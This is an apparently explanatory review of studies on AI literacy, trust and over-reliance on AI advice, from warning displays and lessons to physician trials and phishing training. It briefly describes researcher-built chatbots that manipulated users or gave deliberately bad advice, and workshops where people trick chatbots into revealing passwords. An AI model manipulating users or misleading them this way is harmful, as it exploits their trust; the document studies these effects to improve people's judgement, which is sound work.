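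Trust in AI assistants in general followed a different pattern, falling modestly in both groups. Participants rated it before the conversation and again after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation. For example, average comfort with acting on an assistant's advice without double-checking it dropped from 3.3 to 3.0 among people who had not seen the display and from 3.5 to 3.1 among those who had. Only one of the four ratings, on whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind, fell significantly more among people who had seen the display.

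So a questionnaire about AI in general would have shown almost no difference between two groups whose beliefs had shifted by very different amounts. General trust may have fallen in both groups because they had just found out that a chatbot had tried to manipulate them. It's hard to be sure without a group that talked to an honest chatbot.

The same gap makes the effect on beliefs harder to interpret. Every participant got advice with a harmful aim, so the display may have helped people recognize manipulation, or it may have made them distrust the assistant in general. In the second case, they might also have resisted good advice that carried the same warnings.

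DISARM also had the advantage of getting its information from the chatbot's own plan. When Smith and colleagues used a separate language model to detect manipulation from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human readers. People therefore can't yet count on a display like this to warn them in ordinary use.

### Doubting the advice and following it

Even people who suspect that an assistant is wrong may do what it recommends. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer for working from home with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four letters, leaving the disk unencrypted or turning off the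 automatic screen lock.

Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. That implies they followed it in 20 of the 30 tasks, but Lit and colleagues elsewhere give a total of 16. Either way, people followed the bad advice in more than half of the tasks.

Four participants gave the chatbot very low trust ratings for a task but followed its bad advice anyway. One, who knew nothing about configuring firewalls, did what the chatbot recommended despite having "little confidence" that it was correct. Another disliked AI and thought a chatbot shouldn't help ordinary people secure their computers, but still opened two network ports because the chatbot recommended it.

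The set-up encouraged participants to follow the chatbot. They had no internet access and had instructions to complete each task based on its advice. A person who doubted the advice and didn't know what else to do could only follow it or leave the task unfinished. The study had 15 participants in a laboratory, so we can't infer from the percentages how common this is elsewhere. But the cases show why a fall in trust may not change what people do, particularly when they have nothing better to rely on.

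People resisted the chatbot's advice most when they understood the danger. When it advised them to turn off the screen lock, most distrusted the advice because they knew what could happen to an unlocked computer. Few knew as much about firewalls or antivirus software.

Correct directions could also make bad advice seem more trustworthy. On the screen lock task, one participant's trust rating rose from 2 to 3 out of 5, apparently because the chatbot accurately described where to find the setting it wrongly recommended turning off. People can check directions immediately by looking at the screen, and they seem to have treated correct directions as evidence that the advice was correct too.

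### What a successful attack reveals

A player who gets a chatbot to reveal a password knows straight away that it has failed. This is ground-truth feedback, but only about whether the chatbot keeps to its rules. If the chatbot says something false about history during the game, the player is no better able to notice the error than the people in Experiment 2.

Afterwards, the player goes back to using an assistant without feedback, the situation in which people learned least. Ordinary use is therefore unlikely to teach what the workshop left out, unless people look up some of the assistant's answers themselves.

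Organisers could provide the missing feedback by adding ordinary questions with an answer key. Participants would write down their own answer, ask the assistant, make a final decision and then see the correct answer. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, four rounds of a similar exercise were enough to change what people did on the fifth question. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session or carried over to a different assistant.

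However, a representative set of questions might well increase people's reliance on a good assistant, because most participants would see it get everything right, as the helpful model did. Organisers could choose questions that the assistant often gets wrong, but that would give a false impression of how often it fails.

It may be better to give participants a separate record for each kind of question, such as one for ten simple factual questions and another for ten photographs with objects to count. They would then have a reason to trust some answers more than others.

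Feedback exercises could also include attacks. One player could secretly instruct a model to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, as the researchers did. Another player would talk to the model, decide whether to accept its answer and then learn the correct one. The attacker would see how convincing a false explanation can be, and the other player would practise judging answers without knowing in advance which were wrong. Organisers could score the second player for accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones, so that rejecting everything wouldn't win.

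## Reading about a chatbot's limits before using it

Exercises with secret attackers and answer keys take time to organise, while a page of text about a chatbot's mistakes takes almost none. To justify the extra time, a model-breaking workshop has to improve people's reliance on AI more than a few minutes of reading does.

Many employers already have a legal reason to teach AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and skill in using and judging them. Since July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy among their staff. Employers don't have to guarantee that any particular person reaches a given level. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), this requirement replaced a stricter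 duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy as far as possible.

There is some reason to expect AI literacy to help. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues of clinicians who saw an AI's recommendations while choosing treatments. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But this comparison counts right and wrong recommendations together, so the lower agreement may not reflect better judgement. People who know a lot about machine learning may also differ in other ways. Puppart and Aru avoided this second problem by running an experiment that assigned an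 AI literacy lesson at random.

### Four minutes of reading and eight puzzles

The participants were in their last year of school in Estonia, and nearly all were 18. The researchers told them that the study was about motivation, so that they wouldn't be on their guard. Each student read one of two texts about ChatGPT, either a control text or a lesson. The control text described ChatGPT and its uses, such as translating and summarising. The lesson started with the same description, then explained how ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of a text, what kinds of mistake it makes and how to use it wisely. It included screenshots of real errors. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the lesson and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

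They then tried eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. With each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four answers were right. The other four looked plausible at first but contained mistakes a careful reader could find. In one, the model's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams.

Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer to each puzzle. If they declined, they chose from four other options, so anyone who declined a right answer was certain to get that puzzle wrong.

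The 19 students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the 17 controls. This difference wasn't significant. The published p-value of 0.236 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.47. The lesson group also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the controls, and this difference was significant (p = 0.025).

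Judged by students' feedback alone, the lesson would have looked like a success. Students who had read it felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, with an average rating of 3.42 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.77 for the controls. They also felt they knew more about how ChatGPT works. They didn't feel significantly better informed about its limits, perhaps because they had already heard about them.

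### More suspicion without better judgement

Signal detection theory makes it possible to separate suspicion from judgement here. The controls accepted 80.9% of right answers and 55.9% of wrong ones, and the students who had read the lesson accepted 63.2% and 48.7%. This gives

$$d'_{\text{control}} = z(0.809)-z(0.559) \approx 0.874-0.148 \approx 0.73$$

$$d'_{\text{lesson}} = z(0.632)-z(0.487) \approx 0.336+0.033 \approx 0.37$$

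Response bias, c, rises from −0.51 to −0.15, so this resembles the general distrust of result A.

This calculation is rough because it uses group averages and each student judged only four right answers and four wrong ones. If every decision counts as independent, the 95% interval is about −1.0 to +0.25 for the change in d′ and +0.06 to +0.66 for the change in c. This is fairly good evidence that the lesson made students more suspicious, but only weak evidence that it made their judgement worse.

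Puppart and Aru thought general distrust was a poor explanation, because it should also have led students to accept fewer wrong answers. But these students did accept fewer, by about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. A fall of about 18 points, as large as the one for right answers, is well within that range.

The same interval shows that the experiment can't rule out much. With 36 people, it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a moderate benefit (half a standard deviation). Puppart and Aru suggest that any effect on over-reliance is probably not large, but their data are also consistent with a useful reduction.

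The finding about right answers has weaknesses too. Two of the four puzzles account for 31 of the 41 rejections, so the result depends heavily on how students reacted to those two. The researchers also left out five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, but had no matching rule for the much shorter control text. The lesson group may therefore have ended up with more careful students, who might have rejected more answers anyway.

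Rejecting a wrong answer from the chatbot didn't help these students much. Across both groups, they did this 69 times and then chose the right answer 22 times, or 32%. Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. As with the hotel reviews in the experiment by He and colleagues, people had little other basis for an answer once they doubted the AI.

The lesson didn't make students think for longer, either. The lesson group took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide, and the control group took 1.64. Students who took longer over the chatbot's wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that slow thinking protects against over-reliance. But those who took longer over the right answers also tended to reject more of them. Perhaps the slower students were trying to solve the puzzles themselves and trusted their own result, whether or not it was correct.

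If the acceptance rates stayed the same with an assistant that is right 97% of the time, then out of every 1,000 answers, students who had read the lesson would reject about 170 more right ones than the controls and accept about two fewer wrong ones.

Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also cover what language models do well. Their text listed only general strengths, such as being available at any time. Knowing which kinds of puzzle the model usually solves might help more.

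### Warnings that seemed to help

Other researchers have had better results. According to Puppart and Aru, a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin found that people over-relied on an AI less after reading a short warning that it performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel tested a five-minute AI literacy text, mainly with university students, and reported that it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

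Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested an even shorter warning. They added one sentence to a language model's advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". They recruited 400 American adults online. About 100 saw the advice with this reminder, about 100 saw it without, and the rest saw advice altered in other ways.

Everyone answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

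When people estimate a number, they can go part of the way towards the advice, and Bo and colleagues measured how far they went:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In the table below, anyone who moved more than halfway toward the advice counts as accepting it. Advice on the jars counts as right if following it would have improved the person's first estimate. For both of Bo and colleagues' tasks, the table leaves out cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice. The values of d′ and c come from the published acceptance rates.

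| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, control text | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Puppart and Aru, lesson | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic, no reminder | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic, reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Bo and colleagues, jars, no reminder | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
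| Bo and colleagues, jars, reminder | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the right advice. This looks like result B, in which people become better at telling right advice from wrong. On the jars, the reminder didn't change d′ but made people more cautious about all advice.

The evidence for the improvement on logic questions is weaker than the reported p-value implies. Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But their table gives a p-value of 0.5 for two groups with identical rates, which suggests the tests were one-sided. A two-sided test of the increase would give about 0.08. The reminder also made no significant difference to how many logic questions people got right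 in the end.

The ratio can also reward general suspicion. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a ratio of 1.5 and a d′ of 1.03. If they become suspicious enough to accept only half of the right answers, and their d′ stays the same, they will accept about 15% of the wrong ones. Their ratio rises to 3.3, although they are no better at telling right from wrong. Suspicion can't explain the result on the logic questions, where people accepted no less of the right advice, but anyone evaluating a workshop by this ratio alone could easily mistake suspicion for judgement.

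Another group saw pink and red highlights on words that the model had been uncertain about when it wrote them. On the logic questions, they accepted only 38% of the wrong advice, but also only 52% of the right advice. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlights did. So more detailed information about a model's uncertainty didn't work better than a plain reminder.

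### Why the results might differ

The most useful difference between the texts may be what people learned from them. Chiang and Yin's warning described a particular situation where the AI did worse, so it gave people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. The Estonian lesson described ChatGPT's weaknesses in general, and a student who has learned that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up still doesn't know whether it has solved a particular puzzle.

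That can't be the whole explanation, because the reminder that Bo and colleagues used was just as general. But their reminder appeared beside every answer, while people were deciding what to do with that answer. The Estonian students read their lesson before they started and had to remember it. Bo and colleagues' participants had also worked out their own answer before they saw any advice, so they could compare the two.

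Whether people can check an answer probably matters too. People can reread a logic question and look for a gap in the model's argument, but they can't count beans hidden behind other beans. This would explain why the same reminder seemed to improve judgement on the logic questions but only made people more cautious when estimating beans. However, people who saw the reminder spent only slightly longer on the advice, so it isn't clear that they did much extra checking.

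The Estonian students had less reason to choose carefully, because they all entered a draw for book vouchers regardless of how many puzzles they got right, whereas Bo and colleagues paid for correct answers. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the lesson's effect comes from 36 people and the reminder's benefit is borderline significant.

A reminder is so easy to add that it would be a good baseline for a workshop to beat, but its effect may not last. Participants saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same message under every answer may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff and others do with repeated false alarms. In the spacecraft simulation, too, a warning alone often wasn't enough.

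### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Four minutes may be too little, and longer or more interactive teaching could do better. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, the training had to include hands-on practice.

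The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual sources. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three doctors who didn't know who was in which group then scored the participants' reasoning, including the diagnoses they had considered, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed.

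Doctors with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for doctors with some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These gaps appeared even though consulting ChatGPT was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so.

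The average understates the loss on the cases that contained errors. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted gap on those three was about 28 points.

This shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to a language model's mistakes. The training may still have helped, but every doctor in the trial had received it, so we don't know whether untrained doctors would have done much worse or the same. Researchers would have to assign the training at random to find out.

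The gap also doesn't show how much harm the flawed advice did compared with no advice, because the trial had no group that worked without AI. In the three altered cases, the second group received a wrong suggestion in place of the correct one the first group saw, so some of the gap could come from losing that help. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, mistakenly describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians.

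According to the same announcement, an AI literacy programme raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial. This seems to be the trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which tested whether trained doctors benefit from access to a language model. All 60 participants had training, so the gain can't be attributed to the training alone. It does suggest how much accuracy doctors could lose if a lesson made them suspicious enough to ignore good advice.

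### Showing doctors which answers to doubt

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help trained doctors without teaching them more about AI in general. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. As before, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

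Some of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw a separate rating, shown as a number and a traffic light, which averaged the ratings from three language models of different families.

Doctors who had this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had already had AI training, so the result suggests that they still had room to improve after it, and that signals about individual answers could help.

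Unlike the Estonian lesson or a general reminder, the traffic lights gave people different information about different answers. Reasonably accurate ratings could raise d′ even if the doctors got no better at spotting errors themselves. But the overall score doesn't show whether this happened, because it combines cases with and without errors. Doctors might have rejected more of the flawed recommendations and also some of the sound ones. The trial also tested the two kinds of information together, so it can't show how much the figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy contributed.

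The method may work less well on errors that nobody planted. The researchers inserted their errors into a model's recommendations, and other models may catch such insertions fairly easily. When a model makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one, so the light could be green despite the mistake.

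## Hands-on AI lessons that involve no attack

Attacking a chatbot differs from reading about one in two ways. It is hands-on, and its aim is to make the model fail. In some hands-on lessons that involve no attack, participants pretend to be a language model, practise questioning one, build their own chatbot or look for an AI's mistakes with ordinary requests. If these lessons improve people's judgement, a workshop may not need the attack.

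### Playing the part of a language model

LLMimic is a 15-minute game, approximately, in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word of a text, then answers questions by imitating examples, and finally chooses the better of two acceptable replies. A score changes after each choice, and short notes explain ideas such as why models make things up. Part of the game covers how models persuade people, for example with emotional appeals.

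In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the game on 274 American adults, assigning 141 to play it and 133 to watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Afterwards, the players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for the viewers. Trust in AI's answers fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among viewers. When the researchers measured trust the second time, they asked people to judge from their experience in the study so far, and this change in wording may explain some of the fall.

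Some of the players' higher self-ratings seem unjustified. Players rated their ability to choose tools for programming an AI at 4.85 out of 7, compared with 4.10 for viewers, although the game involved no programming. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for their ability to notice and prevent AI's influence on their decisions, which are the skills most relevant to overtrust.

Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second tried to get money out of people by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose among five New York hotels and promoted certain ones as "Featured". Participants knew the money was imaginary, but the researchers asked them to act as if it were real.

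| | Watched the video | Played LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Paid the manipulative chatbot | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Chose the promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Fan and colleagues found that players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = 0.045). This result is fragile. None of the three differences is significant on its own, and more of the players happened to get the manipulative chatbot, which persuaded the fewest people in both groups. Comparing players with viewers of the same chatbot, with no other adjustments, shrinks the combined gap from 11 percentage points to about 9 (p ≈ 0.1).

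The game also seems to have made people warier of good and bad requests alike. If the charity's request is one that people can reasonably accept and the manipulative chatbot's is one they should refuse, then d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, is 1.16 for the viewers and 1.14 for the players. The response bias, c, rises from −0.12 to 0.07, which is a shift towards refusing. The calculation is rough because different people met each chatbot, but the result looks more like general distrust than better judgement. Fan and colleagues accept that the game built a general resistance, though they also see signs of discernment.

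The amounts people paid are one such sign. Including people who paid nothing, the average donation was about $47 among viewers and $50 among players, while the average payment to the manipulative chatbot was $20 among viewers and $11 among players. But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot anything, so a few large payments could explain the difference.

Neither people's self-rated AI literacy nor their self-rated trust predicted whether a chatbot would persuade them, and neither explained the difference between players and viewers.

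### The same lesson with and without interaction

The LLMimic players learned different things from the people who watched the video, so we can't tell from the experiment whether playing a game mattered. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, made a fairer comparison among 605 American adults. One group used interactive web tutorials in which they could change settings and see how an AI system responded. Another read the same explanations in a PDF, and a third had no tutorial. Each person answered multiple-choice questions about real incidents on one of four topics, such as fairness or language models. One question was based on an Amazon recruiting tool that had ranked women lower.

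After adjustment for scores on an earlier test, people who read the PDF scored about 1 percentage point lower than people who used the interactive version, and people with no tutorial scored about 4 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues still call the interactive tutorials effective, largely because the people who used them improved. But people who had no tutorial also improved on some topics, probably because they were taking a similar test for the second time.

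The interactive group scored 14 points higher than the untaught group, after adjustment, on questions about topics outside its own tutorial. Its lead over the PDF readers was 6 points, which could easily be chance. This is some evidence that the tutorials taught people something general, but little evidence that the interaction was responsible.

The language model tutorial had the least encouraging result. Test performance fell somewhat in all three groups, but people who used the interactive version raised their rating of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. The PDF readers' self-ratings also rose significantly.

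### Practice at questioning a chatbot

The best behavioural evidence comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they make mistakes. The class first discussed common problems in chatbots' answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt (the text a user types to a model). They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it and judged the result. If necessary, they improved the prompt or asked another question.

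Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupils could use or replace. Half of these prompts left out important information and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, but the pupils didn't know this. The analysis compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 from other classes who had not. Which classes attended depended on the school timetable, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science.

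The workshop group used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. The groups didn't differ significantly in their use of good prompts (74.4% and 79.2%). When the workshop group used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. When judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, they also distinguished better between answers to good prompts and answers to poor ones. Their own final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

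This looks more like result B than anything the Estonian reading lesson achieved. However, pupils in the workshop group were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones (average d′ of 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the other group; p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed.

Acting well matters because rejecting a good suggestion can lower scores. Pupils without the workshop scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while pupils from the workshop scored 1.6 points higher. The workshop pupils seem to have learned to write a decent replacement, which people who have only become suspicious may not know how to do.

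The workshop's effect on overtrust is less clear, because the chatbot's weak answers mostly came from weak prompts. Pupils could often fix those answers by asking a better question, but that doesn't help much when a model gives a fluent, false answer to a good question. Clerc and colleagues say they didn't teach or test three important skills: spotting when a model is merely agreeing with its user, deciding not to use AI at all, and checking facts against outside sources.

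Self-ratings were again a poor guide to pupils' behaviour and performance. The workshop changed what pupils did but hardly changed their opinions of AI. Across both groups, the quality of pupils' final answers had almost no correlation with those opinions (r = 0.01) or with pupils' ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking (r = 0.04).

### Building a chatbot

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 American schoolchildren built chatbots for study or fun. The children wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and used sliders to set traits such as how confident it sounded. They tested their chatbots, tried their classmates' and made revisions.

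The 24 middle-school and 15 high-school pupils rated themselves before and after on a scale that appears to run from −2 to 2. Average awareness of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, rose from 0.81 to 1.35 in the younger group and from 1.04 to 1.65 in the older one. Confidence in creating trustworthy chatbots rose more, from 0.10 to 1.06 and from 0.49 to 1.49 respectively. The study had no comparison group.

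The researchers measured many behaviours, including every change to a chatbot's settings, but not whether pupils accepted fewer wrong answers afterwards. The closest measure was a statement in the awareness questionnaire, "I regularly fact-check AI-generated responses before trusting them". Pupils could agree with it even if they didn't fact-check.

The chatbots the pupils built suggest that awareness didn't always change their idea of a good chatbot. On a three-point scale, the middle-school pupils set their chatbots' confidence at 2.62 on average, compared with 2.29 for the high-school pupils. Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots in the middle-school group were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil, who had built one chatbot for science and another to give false answers, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. Judging a chatbot this way is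 sensible if it is a toy, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe an answer.

The software also had a hidden feature that might have taught pupils the wrong lesson. To expose pupils to some errors, it sometimes replaced a chatbot's replies with false but fluent ones while the chatbot's instructions were vague or inconsistent, and stopped once the instructions improved. One pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to always double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot" because its displayed reasoning now mentioned double-checking. But the better instructions may just have switched off the planted errors. Pupils could conclude that telling a model to be careful makes it reliable, which would increase their overtrust.

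The version for the youngest children dealt with errors more directly. In the lessons described in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), children turned a toy into a talking chatbot, and teachers could add factual errors to its answers. The children then checked the toy's answers against their reading material, which gave them practice at looking up the correct answer.

### Teenagers looking for an AI's mistakes

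Auditing an AI system means giving it many varied inputs and checking the outputs for errors or bias. It falls between ordinary use and attack, because the auditor looks for failures but doesn't have to trick the system into them. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran two-hour sessions with 17 teenagers, most with some computing experience. They asked the teenagers to "break" an AI image generator, Google's image search and Google's search bar suggestions. An output counted as a break if it was wrong or harmful, or if the teenager disagreed with it.

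Every participant succeeded, many with ordinary requests. One asked for pictures of a "soccer player" and a "ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. A student who talks a chatbot into an A in Hack Your Grade can attribute the chatbot's failure to their own cunning, but that's harder when the request was only two words long. Auditing should therefore make it easier to expect failures in everyday use.

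Comparing two requests also helps people see a pattern. A single picture of a male footballer isn't a mistake, and the bias appears only across several pictures. People can learn when to be careful from such a pattern, just as they can from a model's weakness at counting.

The teenagers were best at finding factual errors in subjects they knew well. A girl who crocheted noticed that the stitches in a generated picture weren't real stitches, and another spotted that a shark was the wrong species. When participants wrote in their logs that they had broken the AI, the researchers agreed in all 32 cases, so the participants raised few false alarms. This doesn't show how many errors they missed.

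The teenagers looked for different problems after a 15-minute lesson on bias. Prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% of the total to 48%, while prompts that checked facts fell from 17% to 5%. The study had no comparison group, so some of this change may have happened on a second attempt even without the lesson. But it fits the result from the spacecraft simulation, where students learned to watch for the kind of failure they had met in training. A workshop about bias might therefore do little to help people notice factual errors, such as a wrong date.

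Solyst and colleagues studied how teenagers audit AI, but didn't test whether the teenagers relied on it differently afterwards. Just telling them that AI makes mistakes would have added little. Before they started, one participant had already said that AI will "confidently say wrong answers as right ones".

Puzzles can also give children a task they do better than AI. Neuroscience News' *Kids Outsmart AI in Puzzle Game That Builds Critical Thinking* describes a game based on ARC tasks, visual logic puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI. Children solve a puzzle themselves and compare their answer with a chatbot's, so they can tell when it is wrong. They also see that it can give a poor explanation for a right answer. But the lesson works only while the chatbot gets the puzzles wrong, so teachers would need to replace the puzzles as models improve.

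### Could greater confidence increase over-reliance?

Several of these lessons raised people's opinion of their own skills, as do other courses. In the course described in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' confidence in detecting hallucinations rose from 2.88 to 4.08 out of 5, the largest gain among eight skills. The students may have got better at detection, but a confidence rating can't show that. Detection can be very hard even for people with relevant training. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees were right only 55% of the time when they tried to detect hallucinations, and 44% of the time in complex cases.

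The effect of overconfidence should depend on what people are overconfident about. People who overrate their own answers have a reason to reject the AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence relied too little on AI. But people who overrate their ability to spot an AI's mistakes have a reason to skip checking, and could rely on it too much.

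A simple model shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose an assistant is wrong a share e of the time, and a user expects to notice a share s of its errors just by reading the answer. If a missed error costs L and looking something up costs k, then it seems worth checking an answer that looks fine when, roughly,

$$e\,(1-s)\,L > k$$

Suppose an AI model is wrong 3% of the time, a missed error wastes 100 minutes and a check takes one minute. A user who believes they notice 40% of errors without checking expects to lose 1.8 minutes per answer if they skip the check, so checking is worthwhile. If a course convinces the same user that they would notice 90%, the expected loss seems to fall to 0.3 minutes and checking no longer seems worthwhile. If they still notice only 40%, the course has made them more likely to accept wrong answers, even though skipping the check is sensible given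 what they believe.

There is little direct evidence that these lessons make people overconfident and therefore easier to mislead. Players of LLMimic rated their AI literacy higher than viewers did and were, if anything, harder to persuade. But they felt hardly any more able to resist AI's influence than the viewers did, so the experiment barely tests whether overconfidence makes people easier to mislead. The students in Puppart and Aru's experiment felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely after their lesson, but they didn't accept more wrong answers.

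The risk may grow with time if people keep their confidence but lose the habit of checking. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes a study in which students engaged critically with a model at first but gradually came to rely on its direct answers. Students like these might stay confident because they remember being good at catching errors.

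Lessons can work without making people feel more skilled. The French workshop changed how pupils questioned a chatbot but barely changed their opinions of AI. Teachers who want to prevent overconfidence could ask participants to predict how many errors they will find in a set of answers, then show them how many they missed.

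## Simulated phishing at work

Researchers usually test the effect of an AI lesson within minutes or days, on people who know they are in a study. Employers have spent years testing a similar kind of lesson on staff who don't know when the test is coming. They send fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the trick. This is called embedded training because the lesson arrives during ordinary work. It is based on the idea that people learn best just after making a mistake.

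Organisers of model-breaking workshops similarly hope that experiencing a failure will teach people what a warning can't. The phishing trials are also hundreds of times larger than the Estonian experiment with 36 students, so they can detect much smaller effects.

### Ten fake emails at a health system

In 2023, UC San Diego Health sent its staff one fake phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the responses of 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office workers. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups for the whole period. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw either a page of advice or a quiz, about either phishing in general or the email they had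 just fallen for.

| | Clicked (average over the ten emails) | Lessons closed at once | Median time on the lesson | Lessons completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 13.8% | – | – | – |
| General advice | 12.2% | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| General quiz | 11.9% | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Advice about that email | 12.0% | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Quiz about that email | 12.1% | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

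On average, the groups that got lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimated a 9.5% reduction in the odds of clicking (95% interval 5% to 14%). That would lower a click rate of 13.8% to about 12.6%, a small reduction but one that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of email affected click rates far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

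Staff also had to take a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes largely about phishing. People who had finished the course in the past month were about as likely to click as people who had last taken it more than a year before. Everyone had to take the course, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But earlier studies found that people forget what they learn from such courses within months, and these results showed no sign of that.

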